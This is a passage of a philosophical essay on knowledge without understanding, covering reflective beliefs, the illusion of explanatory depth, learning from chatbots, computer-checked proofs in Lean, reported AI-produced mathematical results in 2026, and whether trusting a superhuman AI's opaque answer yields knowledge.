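Mercier (2017), in *Reflective Beliefs*, applies this to religion. A Christian who believes that God knows everything will say so when asked, but she may still try to hide a thought from him or attract his attention. Mercier argues that people think of anyone who acts and perceives as having limits, and that nothing they could see or easily infer would give them the idea of someone without limits. So her belief stays reflective, and its main effect is that she affirms it.

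The psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil tested this kind of gap in 1996. University students told them that God can do any number of things at once. The students also read short stories. In one, a boy trapped in a river prays while God is answering a prayer in another part of the world, and before long God frees him. When the students answered questions about the story, many remembered that God had finished answering the first prayer before he helped the boy, a detail that was not in the story.

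The wording could have caused some of these mistakes, since "before long" suggests a delay. Barrett and Keil therefore tried similar stories about an imaginary supercomputer with God's powers, and readers made fewer such mistakes. People seem to follow a story about God by thinking of him as something like a person, who has to deal with one request at a time.

The result fits Sperber's theory but can be explained without it. Barrett and Keil suggested that people have two concepts of God, a theological one for answering questions and a human-like one for following events. Neither concept has to depend on a source. Similarly, an English tourist in France might step off the kerb and look the wrong way, even though she understands which side the French drive on and has seen it for herself by watching the traffic all morning. She fails to use what she knows because an older habit is quicker.

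In 2012 Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel found a similar delay with science. They asked students to judge statements true or false as fast as possible. Science and intuition agree on some of the statements, such as "The Moon revolves around the Earth", and disagree on others, such as "The Earth revolves around the Sun". Students were slower and less accurate when the two disagreed, although they had known many of these facts since childhood. Shtulman and Valcarcel concluded that scientific knowledge suppresses earlier intuitions without replacing them.

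This supports Sperber less than it seems to. Nearly everyone accepts both statements on a teacher's word, so if the delay came from holding a claim on authority, people should also be slow to judge the one about the Moon. A defender of Sperber can reply, using a condition from Mercier, that a claim someone has been told can become a plain fact in her mind if perception or simple inference could have supplied it. People can watch the Moon cross the sky, but nobody feels the Earth move. That may be right, but then both explanations predict the delay in the same cases, where a claim goes against what people see, so response times cannot show which is correct.

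Claims like the pharmacist's would make a better test, because the customer has no intuitions about CYP3A4 that the claim could contradict. Experimenters could tell people a few facts of this sort, which they would only half understand, along with some they would fully understand. If people could draw a simple conclusion from each fact when asked, but failed to draw it unprompted only from the half-understood ones, a rival intuition could not explain the failure, and Sperber's theory would have much better support.

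### Whether people notice

The customer knows that he doesn't know what CYP3A4 is, but people are often worse at noticing that they don't know how something works. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After trying to explain some of the devices step by step, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for explanations than for facts such as the names of capital cities, perhaps because someone who can't remember a capital notices at once.

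These people knew what a zip was, so they overestimated their understanding why, not their comprehension. The experiment therefore does little to undermine Burge's principle that people may assume they understand words that seem clear to them. It is more of a problem for the view that feeling something makes sense is a sign of explanatory understanding. The boy who hears that faulty wiring burned his house down may feel satisfied with the answer until a friend asks him what the wiring did.

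Misjudging one's understanding also differs from misjudging one's test performance. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) points out that a person can predict her performance only on a task she knows something about, whereas feeling that she has understood an explanation is a broader judgement that includes how good she thinks the explanation was. The biology student could correctly predict that she would pass a quiz on what the pharmacist said and still be wrong to think she understands why the juice is dangerous.

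*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people read explanations of how an AI system made its decisions. They felt that they understood the system, but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. Handling similar cases is one of the abilities on Hills's list, so these people felt they understood but had little of the benefit of understanding.

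People can also feel that they understand something because others understand it. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb (2016) told people about invented natural phenomena, such as a newly discovered rock that glows. Some read that scientists had fully explained the phenomenon, and others that scientists had not yet explained it. Nobody read the explanation itself, but people rated their own understanding higher when they believed that scientists understood. This effect disappeared when they were told that the scientists' explanation was secret. Assuming that explained phenomena are easier to understand wouldn't account for this, because secrecy makes an explanation unavailable without making the phenomenon any harder.

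Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil (2015) asked people to rate how well they could explain things in several subjects. People who had just searched online for explanations of unrelated things, such as how a zip works, rated themselves higher than people who had not searched. The researchers took this to mean that people confuse knowledge they can look up with knowledge they have.

Both experiments measured how well people thought they understood, not their actual understanding. The results still matter because a listener who thinks she already understands has less reason to ask questions.

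Feeling that one understands may also increase trust. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 128 people saw charts meant to explain an AI system's behaviour, sometimes with a written explanation generated by a language model. They rated both their understanding and their trust higher with the written explanation. The average rise was 0.47 standard deviations of the individual changes for understanding and 0.39 for trust. A statistical analysis suggested that the explanations increased trust partly by increasing felt understanding. That is plausible, but the experimenters could assign only the explanations, not the feeling of understanding, so people who came to trust the charts for some other reason might then have concluded that they understood them.

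### Learning from a chatbot

If being near an explanation is enough to make people feel they understand, a chatbot that can explain almost anything should be especially misleading. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, claim that language models produce "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". Their argument is theoretical, and the experimental results are less clear-cut.

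*Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several of them. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. They learned about it through either Google or ChatGPT, then wrote their advice. In a later experiment on healthy living, everyone used Google, but some saw ordinary results and others saw its AI-written overview. Across the experiments, people who learned from summaries spent less time learning and put less thought into their advice, which was shorter and more similar from person to person.

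*NMSU researcher co-leads national study showing AI prompts passive learning* (New Mexico State University, 2025) describes another experiment, in which 1,979 people received the same findings either as linked web pages or as a ChatGPT-style summary. People felt they had learned less from the summary, so information left out by chatbots can't fully explain why people feel they learn less from them.

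infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 people found advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy when its writer had used a language model, even though they did not know where the advice came from. They were also less willing to follow it.

However, advice is an indirect measure of learning. Someone who put little effort into a task may write down less than she knows, and Hedrih notes that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. Melumad and Yun's evidence for less effort may therefore be clearer than their evidence for less knowledge.

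Their participants who read the summaries said they had learned *less*, the opposite of what the illusion of explanatory depth would suggest. They skipped some of the labour, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues would expect, but they seem to have been aware of it.

Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, tried to measure learning more directly. They assigned each of 194 people one of four debated topics, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and had them list arguments for and against. The participants then researched the topic with either a search engine or a chatbot, listed arguments again, and explained their own view. The researchers counted the new arguments and scored each explanation for coherence and for the perspectives it mentioned.

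| Average | Search engine | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments listed | 2.58 | 2.77 |
| Reasoning score (0 to 4) | 2.85 | 2.82 |
| Felt learning (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 3.85 |
| Time spent with the tool | 329 seconds | 479 seconds |

Neither measure of learning differed significantly between the groups, and participants in both felt they had learned almost the same amount. Chatbot users did not save time either. But most people can argue about school uniforms without any research, so they had little to learn from either tool, and they may have thought of some of the new arguments on the second list themselves. With about 100 people in each group, the study could also have missed a small difference.

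*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) does report the illusion. In the study, 85 participants studied an academic concept and worked on a logic puzzle using one of four versions of a chatbot. Those who used the standard version rated their understanding highly but learned the least. A version that gave guided hints produced the largest gains without a matching rise in frustration. Another, built around explanations involving the student's "future self", took more mental effort, but its users' ratings of their understanding came closest to what they had learned.

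With only about 21 people per version, the exact ranking is uncertain. The study also compared chatbots only with one another, so it can't show that students would have learned more without one. Still, the study may explain why Melumad and Yun found the opposite pattern of feelings. Someone who reads a short summary about vegetables can tell that she has not done much, whereas someone who watches a chatbot solve a logic puzzle can follow every step and easily mistake that for being able to find the solution herself.

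Results on ordinary tests vary widely. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement but did worse on the tests than those who used traditional methods. But in the 12 trials of language models as personal learning aids combined in *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, with 955 students in total, students with the aids knew more, by 0.53 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.94). The results varied so much between trials that the true effect in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.81 to 1.88, and the reviewers rated their certainty as very low. *The calculator analogy* reports that four large meta-analyses from 2025 also found mostly positive effects on achievement, with important caveats.

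There is no single answer to whether people learn from chatbots, because people use them in very different ways. One medical student might ask a chatbot to quiz her on drug interactions, while another asks for a summary and closes the window. Neither can rely on her sense of how well she has understood. In one experiment people overestimated their understanding, in another their sense of understanding fell along with their effort, and in a third it hardly changed.

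## What does anyone gain from a proof that nobody can follow?

Some mathematical proofs now have so many steps that nobody has followed them all. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof normally gives people a reason to believe a theorem without relying on testimony, because in principle anyone can check it alone. If nobody can do that, a mathematician may be no better placed than a customer who takes a pharmacist's word.

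### Simon says

In "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979, reprinted in Tymoczko 1986), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko described this danger with a story about Mars. Martian mathematics develops much as ours did until a genius named Simon appears. He proves many new results by ordinary methods, and other Martians can check his proofs. Then he starts to write that a proof is too long to include but that he has verified it himself. At first he does this only for lemmas (lesser results used to prove a theorem) that involve sorting through many cases. Later he does it for more abstract lemmas, and then for theorems. Other Martians can often prove these results themselves. When they can't, they still accept the results, under the heading "Simon says", because they admire him so much.

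Tymoczko thought this would no longer be mathematics, whatever the Martians called it. In his variations, Simon might be a revered political leader, or a mystic who teaches that a morally good Martian can always see the right answer. Other Martians might begin to write "Simon says" to support claims Simon never made, because they can't prove them any other way. Tymoczko argued that "by computer" is the same kind of appeal to authority. If we accept it and reject "Simon says", it can only be because we have strong evidence that computers are reliable and none that Simon is.

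The Martians do have some evidence that Simon is reliable. Suppose he announces 100 theorems without proof, and they prove 80 and refute none. That record is excellent, but it covers only the theorems that were easy enough for them to prove. The other 20 are probably harder, so Simon is more likely to have made a mistake in those. A computer working through a long list of similar cases is easier to trust, because the cases people can check by hand are much like the rest.

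### Four colours

Tymoczko had a real theorem in mind, the four-colour theorem. It says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map of connected countries so that countries sharing a stretch of border have different colours. Thomas recounts in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that Francis Guthrie noticed in 1852, while colouring a map of the English counties, that four colours were enough.

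To prove that four colours are enough for every map, mathematicians suppose that some maps need five and consider one with the fewest countries. If it contained a country with only three neighbours, we could give that country's land to one of them and get a smaller map, which would need only four colours. When we restored the country, its neighbours would use at most three colours, so a fourth would be free for it. The map would then not need five colours, so it can't contain such a country. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries "reducible" if, like this one, it can't occur in a smallest map that needs five colours. Robin Wilson explains that, to complete the proof, it is enough to find a set of reducible arrangements such that every map must contain at least one.

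In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced such a set of nearly 2,000 arrangements, after using a computer to check that each was reducible. Tymoczko said the proof was not "surveyable", meaning that nobody could take in all of that work by reading it. He concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem has changed the meaning of "proof". *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind* quotes his claim that mathematicians can know this theorem only *a posteriori*, from evidence based on experience. They have to trust the computer much as a physicist trusts her instruments.

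Some people trusted Appel and Haken instead. The computer scientist Richard Lipton wrote in *the four color theorem* (2009) that he tended to believe them, though not from first-hand knowledge. He knew Appel's son, who had helped with the programming, and he liked Haken's modesty in claiming only the last fifth of the work. "Someone like that deserves to be right," he wrote. This is uncomfortably close to believing a claim just because of who made it, but personal trust was never the only evidence. Other mathematicians later found a simpler proof, also with a computer, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a program could check from beginning to end.

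Two replies to Tymoczko appeared in 1980. In one, Paul Teller argued that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people check that they have one. We want proofs to be surveyable because we usually check them by reading them. A mathematician who checks one by computer has a new method of checking but the same concept of proof, just as a grocer who buys an electronic scale does not change what weight is. Teller seems right about the concept. But even if Simon's proofs are good ones in the old sense, the Martians still need a reason to think so.

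Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that mathematicians had always relied on experience in this way. Anyone who accepts a proof that includes a calculation has to trust that the method is sound, that the instructions carry it out correctly, that the person or computer following them makes no mistake, and that the reported result is the one obtained. If such trust makes the four-colour theorem empirical, it makes a lot of older mathematics empirical too.

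### Burge on computer proof

Burge denied that relying on a machine makes a person's knowledge merely empirical. "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998) extends his account of testimony to computers. By the last page of a long proof, a mathematician relies on her memory of proving a lemma on the first page. Her memory could fail, but she doesn't use "my memory is reliable" as a premise. Burge thinks memory preserves the reasons she already had and adds no evidence from experience.

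Burge thinks perception plays a similar part in testimony. A listener needs his ears to receive a statement, but under the Acceptance Principle his right to believe it doesn't rest on what he hears. Malmgren (2006) describes the consequence. If the speaker's warrant for a belief is *a priori*, meaning that it doesn't rest on experience, the listener's warrant can be too. If his warrant is also strong enough for knowledge, he can know the thing *a priori* on her word. Burge extends this to computers because an intelligible statement from a machine is also a sign of reason at work, even if only the reason of the people who built and programmed it.

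But mathematicians had reasons to doubt the proof. Programs have bugs, and Appel and Haken had to correct a number of details. Answering such doubts requires empirical evidence about programs and hardware. Burge could say that this evidence only removes a defeater and that the original right to believe is still *a priori*. The dispute with Tymoczko would then be mostly about how to classify the knowledge. On either view, a mathematician can know that four colours are enough without knowing why.

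Burge's principle also requires the statement to be intelligible. The four-colour theorem easily meets this condition, since a child can understand it. The condition is harder to meet when the statement is in computer code.

### How a program checks a proof

Mathematicians now mostly use a programming language called Lean for this kind of checking. Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even.

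1. She writes the statement in Lean. This requires an exact definition of "even", such as that a number is even if it equals some number added to itself.
2. She writes the proof. If *a* = *r* + *r* and *b* = *s* + *s*, then *a* + *b* = (*r* + *s*) + (*r* + *s*), so *a* + *b* is also a number added to itself. A reader accepts the regrouping at a glance, but the Lean proof must include the rules of addition that allow it.
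3. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results. It rejects the proof if any step fails.

The kernel's result does not depend on who wrote the proof, so a mathematician can accept a proof written by an AI model without trusting the model. The Martians, however, can rely only on Simon.

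She still has to trust the axioms, the kernel and the computer it runs on. Lean has already had a "soundness" bug, which can let a false statement pass. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

She also has to know what the code states. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

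The kernel would reject every attempted proof of that statement, so someone would notice the mistake. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone excludes 0 but types "*n* < 0" instead of "*n* ≥ 3". No natural number is less than 0, so the statement is trivially true, and the kernel will accept a very short proof of it. A person who heard only that Lean had verified "Fermat's Last Theorem" would be badly misled.

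Sometimes the statement itself is too long to read comfortably. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. The definitions needed to state the theorem take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the ones for the 26 exceptional groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the code proves it. This is reasonable, because a slip in a definition will usually make a theorem false. But a slip might also make the theorem trivial, as in the example with *n* < 0. Until someone has read and understood the definitions, mathematicians are a little like the driver with the notary's sealed envelope, who knows that the sentence inside is true but hasn't read it.

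### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them the work of an unreleased AI model. They form 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The next day OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

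About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, though none of the three withdrawn ones did. Buzzard writes that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not even *state* the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed it did. One paper, for example, announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. As of mid-November, nobody had run all the necessary tests on many of the others, though Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures.

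OpenAI's most famous claim that autumn concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can, in both a written paper and Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the two versions do not match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

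If so, the theorem is probably true, but a mathematician who studies the paper for its ideas isn't studying the argument that Lean checked. The paper might contain a mistake that the code doesn't. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down without any outside force. At the time, they had not released a numerical certificate that their proof depends on. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving the problem, but it will consider awarding the prize only after a solution has been in print for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it.

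In another case, experts accepted the code without claiming to fully understand the argument. OpenAI asked five physicists to assess a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. They confirmed that the Lean statement matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

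### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge made a second announcement, that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis working with Anthropic's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It implies that the number of primes up to *x* never differs from a certain smooth estimate by much more than the square root of *x*. For instance, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 78,628.

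He released 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note, but no readable proof. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps. He admitted that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense".

The Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof within a day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The statement of the theorem came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already examined it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two programs confirmed that the theorem it proves is the one in Mathlib. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. In Rubinstein's own tests, described in *Alpöge/Claude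 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), all 175,187 files passed and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Someone who runs the checks herself relies on an instrument, as someone reading a thermometer does. Someone who reads the communities' announcement relies on both the instrument and testimony, but anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat the checks. By any ordinary standard, both people now know that the hypothesis is true, provided they understand what it says.

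This knowledge is useful even to people who will never follow the proof. Mathematicians had proved many results by assuming the hypothesis or a more general version of it. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that never gives a wrong answer if the general version holds. Alpöge's code proves the version Miller needed, so the test no longer depends on an unproved assumption.

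### Wanting to know why

Hardly any mathematicians had doubted the Riemann hypothesis, so they wanted an explanation more than confirmation. "We really wanted to know why it was true," said James Maynard of Oxford. William Thurston had described the same wish in "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994). He thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem reflected people's desire to understand the proof and had little to do with doubts about the result. He compared them to someone new to computers who prints a table of the first 10,000 primes, then realises she wanted understanding rather than a list of answers.

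Thurston had seen how a field can suffer when one person proves theorems faster than others can understand them. Early in his career he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Within a few years, other mathematicians were leaving the field. He thought this was partly because his papers assumed background that few readers had, and partly because people expected him to solve everything that was left. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into teaching others his ways of thinking, and the subject grew. After OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, raised a similar worry in an open letter. They warned that the AI companies' rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics.

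De Toffoli and Duede go further and propose that a proof must be intelligible, meaning that people can share it and learn from it. By this standard, Alpöge's code is not a proof. But Teller's distinction still applies. Even if we don't call the code a proof, we should still say that it shows the hypothesis is true, and that is hard to call empty when so many other results depended on the hypothesis. Frank Calegari, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage, tells students in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) that understanding is the goal, but he still welcomed the result. He compared Alpöge to someone who finds the right volume in a library of all possible books and takes it off the shelf without claiming to have written it.

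Readers have learned much less from OpenAI's manuscripts than the number of theorems might suggest. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers said that a human who proved one of the results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, would instantly win a Fields Medal. But Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who tried to read the paper solving one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin. So far, mathematicians have said more about how hard the papers are to read than about what they have learned from them.

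Formal code can still help people understand a proof. The mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own theorems, so a team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean. According to Lean (2026), they verified the proof and simplified it "without fully understanding" it, and Scholze said Lean had helped them find their way through a jungle. But Scholze had written the proof, so the team could ask him what he meant.

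On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the Riemann proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that Rubinstein has explained the basic argument in 15 steps. One central idea is to construct mathematical objects that must be highly divisible but can't be very large. In the simplest case, a whole number from 0 to 999 that is divisible by 1,000 has to be 0. A reader can see why this is true without having to trust Rubinstein or Claude.

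She can't yet go much further by herself. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, reduces the main inequality to 13 hypotheses but doesn't prove them. Other people have used AI to prepare complete accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, but by the end of November no independent mathematician had reviewed either in full.

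## Does trusting a superhuman AI's answer that nobody understands give knowledge?

Mathematicians who can't follow a long proof can still have a program check every step, but few questions outside mathematics have a checker like that. Suppose an engineer gives an AI system her bridge design and site surveys, and asks whether the bridge will stand for a century. The system is superhuman at this work, meaning it does better than the best human engineers. It returns "This design will hold," along with calculations that nobody can follow.

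The engineer at least knows what the sentence means. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever 2024) describes a case where people might not. Lifespans are falling in a community and nobody can work out why, so researchers feed an AI system medical records, weather patterns, crime reports and traffic data. It identifies a crucial factor and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a known disease, or it might fit none of our categories and have no word in any human language. Cappelen and Dever use the made-up word "gloobish" for a feature that such a system signals by flashing a red light. Suppose the light flashes for one town, and the residents start saying that their town is gloobish.

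Someone who trusts either answer might know that it is true. Her belief might instead be about nothing, like the parishioners' belief about Blictris. Or it might be about something definite, and perhaps even be true, but still fall short of knowledge.

### Deferring to a better judge

The case for knowledge is easiest to make for the bridge. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, borrows a definition of an epistemic authority, a source whose word deserves special weight. Roughly, a source is an authority for you if you rightly believe that it is much better placed than you to find out the truth about some subject, and that it is able and prepared to help you find it out. Doctors usually meet this definition, and Lange thinks some AI systems could too.

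Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that an AI system cannot be a genuine expert, because expertise requires understanding. The engineer can accept this and still hold that an AI's answer can give knowledge, just as a sailor can learn from a tide table when the water will rise, even though the table understands nothing about the moon.

Suppose a user judges 90 per cent of designs correctly on her own, and the system judges 98 per cent correctly. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 116 of every 1,000 designs. The system will be right in about 98 of those cases and she will be right in about 18. Unless she can tell which 18, she will be right most often if she accepts the system's answer whenever they differ. Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski used this kind of track-record argument for human authorities. Lange calls the corresponding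 view about machines AI Preemptionism. On this view, a reliable system's verdict should replace the user's own reasons instead of being added to them.

Lange rejects this view. An authority can overlook something that a layperson knows, and when a system has an excellent record, users may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. An opaque system also gives few of the signs, such as hesitation or self-contradiction, that a human expert may show when a question is beyond her competence. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained answer no longer has any reasons for her conclusion.

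On Lange's alternative, the "total evidence" view, the system's answer is one weighty reason among others. In practice the user defers unless one of these conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

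If a retired miner tells the engineer about old tunnels under the east bank that aren't on any survey, she has her own reason to add the tunnels to the site data and ask the AI again.

This is sensible advice, but it gives her less independence than it seems to. When nobody can follow the system's calculations, she can rarely tell what it took into account. If she has no reasons of her own, she should do the same thing on either view.

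Both views are about when to defer, not when someone knows. Still, if the system is reliable about bridges like hers and she has good evidence of this, it is hard to see what more she needs in order to know. She understands the claim and believes it. If it is true, she is right because she relied on a good source, not by luck. She can't give the reasons for it, but neither can a patient who trusts a laboratory's test result. Lange thought in 2025 that few AI systems would easily meet the conditions for this kind of trust, though narrow medical-imaging systems could come close after rigorous clinical testing.

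### An informant or a thermometer?

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system's answer is testimony. Bell (2026) argues in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that most definitions of testimony require a speaker who intends to communicate, and that present AI systems probably have no intentions. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) adds that a language model draws on what people have told each other but provides no speaker who takes responsibility for its output.

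Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, points out that people don't treat a chatbot's answer as an instrument reading, the obvious alternative to treating it as testimony. They expect chatbots to be consistent, count "You're right, I was mistaken" as a correction, and argue with them, which nobody does with a thermometer. In terms Petruzella takes from Miranda Fricker, people treat the chatbot as an informant and the thermometer as a mere source of information.

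Petruzella complains that people argue with chatbots about other topics but dismiss what a chatbot says about its own inner states as patterns learned from human text. The chatbot's statements about the Battle of Hastings come from human text too. This is good evidence that people are inconsistent, but it doesn't show that the outputs are testimony, because people might be wrong to argue with chatbots at all.

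Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, thinks the kind of AI that scientists use is neither an instrument nor an expert. A mercury thermometer works by a physical law, and a computer simulation carries out a procedure that a theory supports, but nobody can similarly interpret the steps inside a large neural network as reasoning about bridges or diseases. Duede also argues that scientists do not stand in the same relation to those steps as they do to a colleague's reasoning. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, respond to another critic of the comparison with experts by arguing that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, similarly holds that instruments that learn blur the boundary between instruments and agents, though she does not credit them with agency in any strong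 sense.

Whether the AI's answer counts as testimony or as an instrument reading could affect whether the engineer needs evidence before believing it. Anti-reductionists would let her accept testimony by default, but nobody is entitled to believe an unfamiliar gauge without evidence that it is reliable. *Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people who get an answer without citations probably do accept it by default, as anti-reductionists describe.

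However, anyone who has heard of chatbots inventing quotations and court cases has a reason to doubt an AI's answer. Citations alone don't remove that reason, since Clark and colleagues mention an experiment in which even random citations raised people's trust. So even if the answer is testimony, the engineer needs evidence that this system is reliable about bridges. With that evidence, she can know that the bridge will hold, whether or not the answer counts as testimony.

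Bell recommends leaving the definition of testimony alone, treating an AI system *as if* it were a human testifier where the two are alike in relevant ways, and seeing what follows. The two differ, however, when it comes to blame. If a consulting engineer carelessly approves a bridge and it falls, people can blame him, but if an AI system's answer was wrong, they have to blame whoever built the system or chose to rely on it.

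### A word that only the machine can apply

The residents who say their town is gloobish got the word from the researchers, who apply it only when the light flashes. Recanati's groundedness thesis requires someone at the end of this chain to use the word without borrowing it from anyone else. If the AI system can't fill that role, the residents' belief seems to have no content.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues' account supports this verdict for language models. They describe a model's answer as a walk through a network of words, where each step depends on probabilities learned from text. They claim that nothing in the process encodes what a word refers to or what would make a sentence true, so the model produces true and false sentences in the same way. This argument is less convincing for a system that sorts hospital records and weather data, because its inputs are measurements of particular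 patients and places, not just text.

In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) argue that a chatbot's words have their ordinary meaning. If someone asks the chatbot Claude for the capital of Spain and it outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain," that sentence is true. They think the chatbot needs no beliefs or intentions for this, because social conventions and the mechanics of human speech are enough to explain what its words mean. They quote the journalist Ezra Klein, who asked GPT-5 to find holiday camps for his children on two awkward dates. It listed almost a dozen real camps, and he enrolled his children in one. People who complain that a chatbot has made something up are also assuming that its words mean something.

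The argument makes it plausible that "This design will hold" means what the engineer thinks it means. But it doesn't help the residents, because English speakers have no convention for "gloobish".

Cappelen and Dever's proposals might help them. Their book *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) builds on externalism, the view that things outside a speaker help determine what her words mean, as other people's usage does in Burge's arthritis example. They think existing versions fit only humans, and they try to remove the features that restrict them in this way. In the later paper, they consider whether AI outputs might get their meaning in a way completely unlike ours.

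That seems to let anything mean anything. Cappelen and Dever imagine Alex, who claims that a pet rock is saying that it is snowing. When Beth objects that rocks have no beliefs, intentions or conventions, Alex answers that rocks work differently, and that the position of the quartz crystals gives the rock this meaning. Cappelen and Dever reply that whatever gives a thing its content must be able to explain that content. If the content is a claim that is true in some situations and false in others, something has to respond differently to those situations, but the crystals stay where they are whether it snows or not.

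The case for the red light is stronger than the case for the rock. Suppose the light flashes for 40 of 400 towns, and over the next ten years lifespans fall in 36 of those 40 but in only 18 of the other 360. The light must be responding to something connected with early death, so "gloobish" seems to have content. In the story of the Blictris, nobody was responding to anything. A smoke alarm responds to smoke without having any beliefs about it, and the system may likewise have no beliefs about the town. If this is right, the groundedness thesis needs a small amendment, so that a chain of borrowing can also end with a device that reliably detects a feature. It may still be unclear which feature the device detects, since two features could occur together in all 400 towns but not elsewhere.

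What the residents gain depends on which of two ways, distinguished by Cappelen and Dever, they borrow the word. In *semantic* deference, "gloobish" just means "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes". Cappelen and Dever think this gives people nothing they didn't already have by quoting the system. In *metasemantic* deference, the word stands for the property itself, and the system only determines which property that is. Recanati gives a similar account of how a patient's word "arthritis" can stand for the disease. Cappelen and Dever warn that metasemantic deference to a machine may not be easy to achieve, because deferring to someone may involve respecting her as a person who knows more, and an AI system may not know anything.

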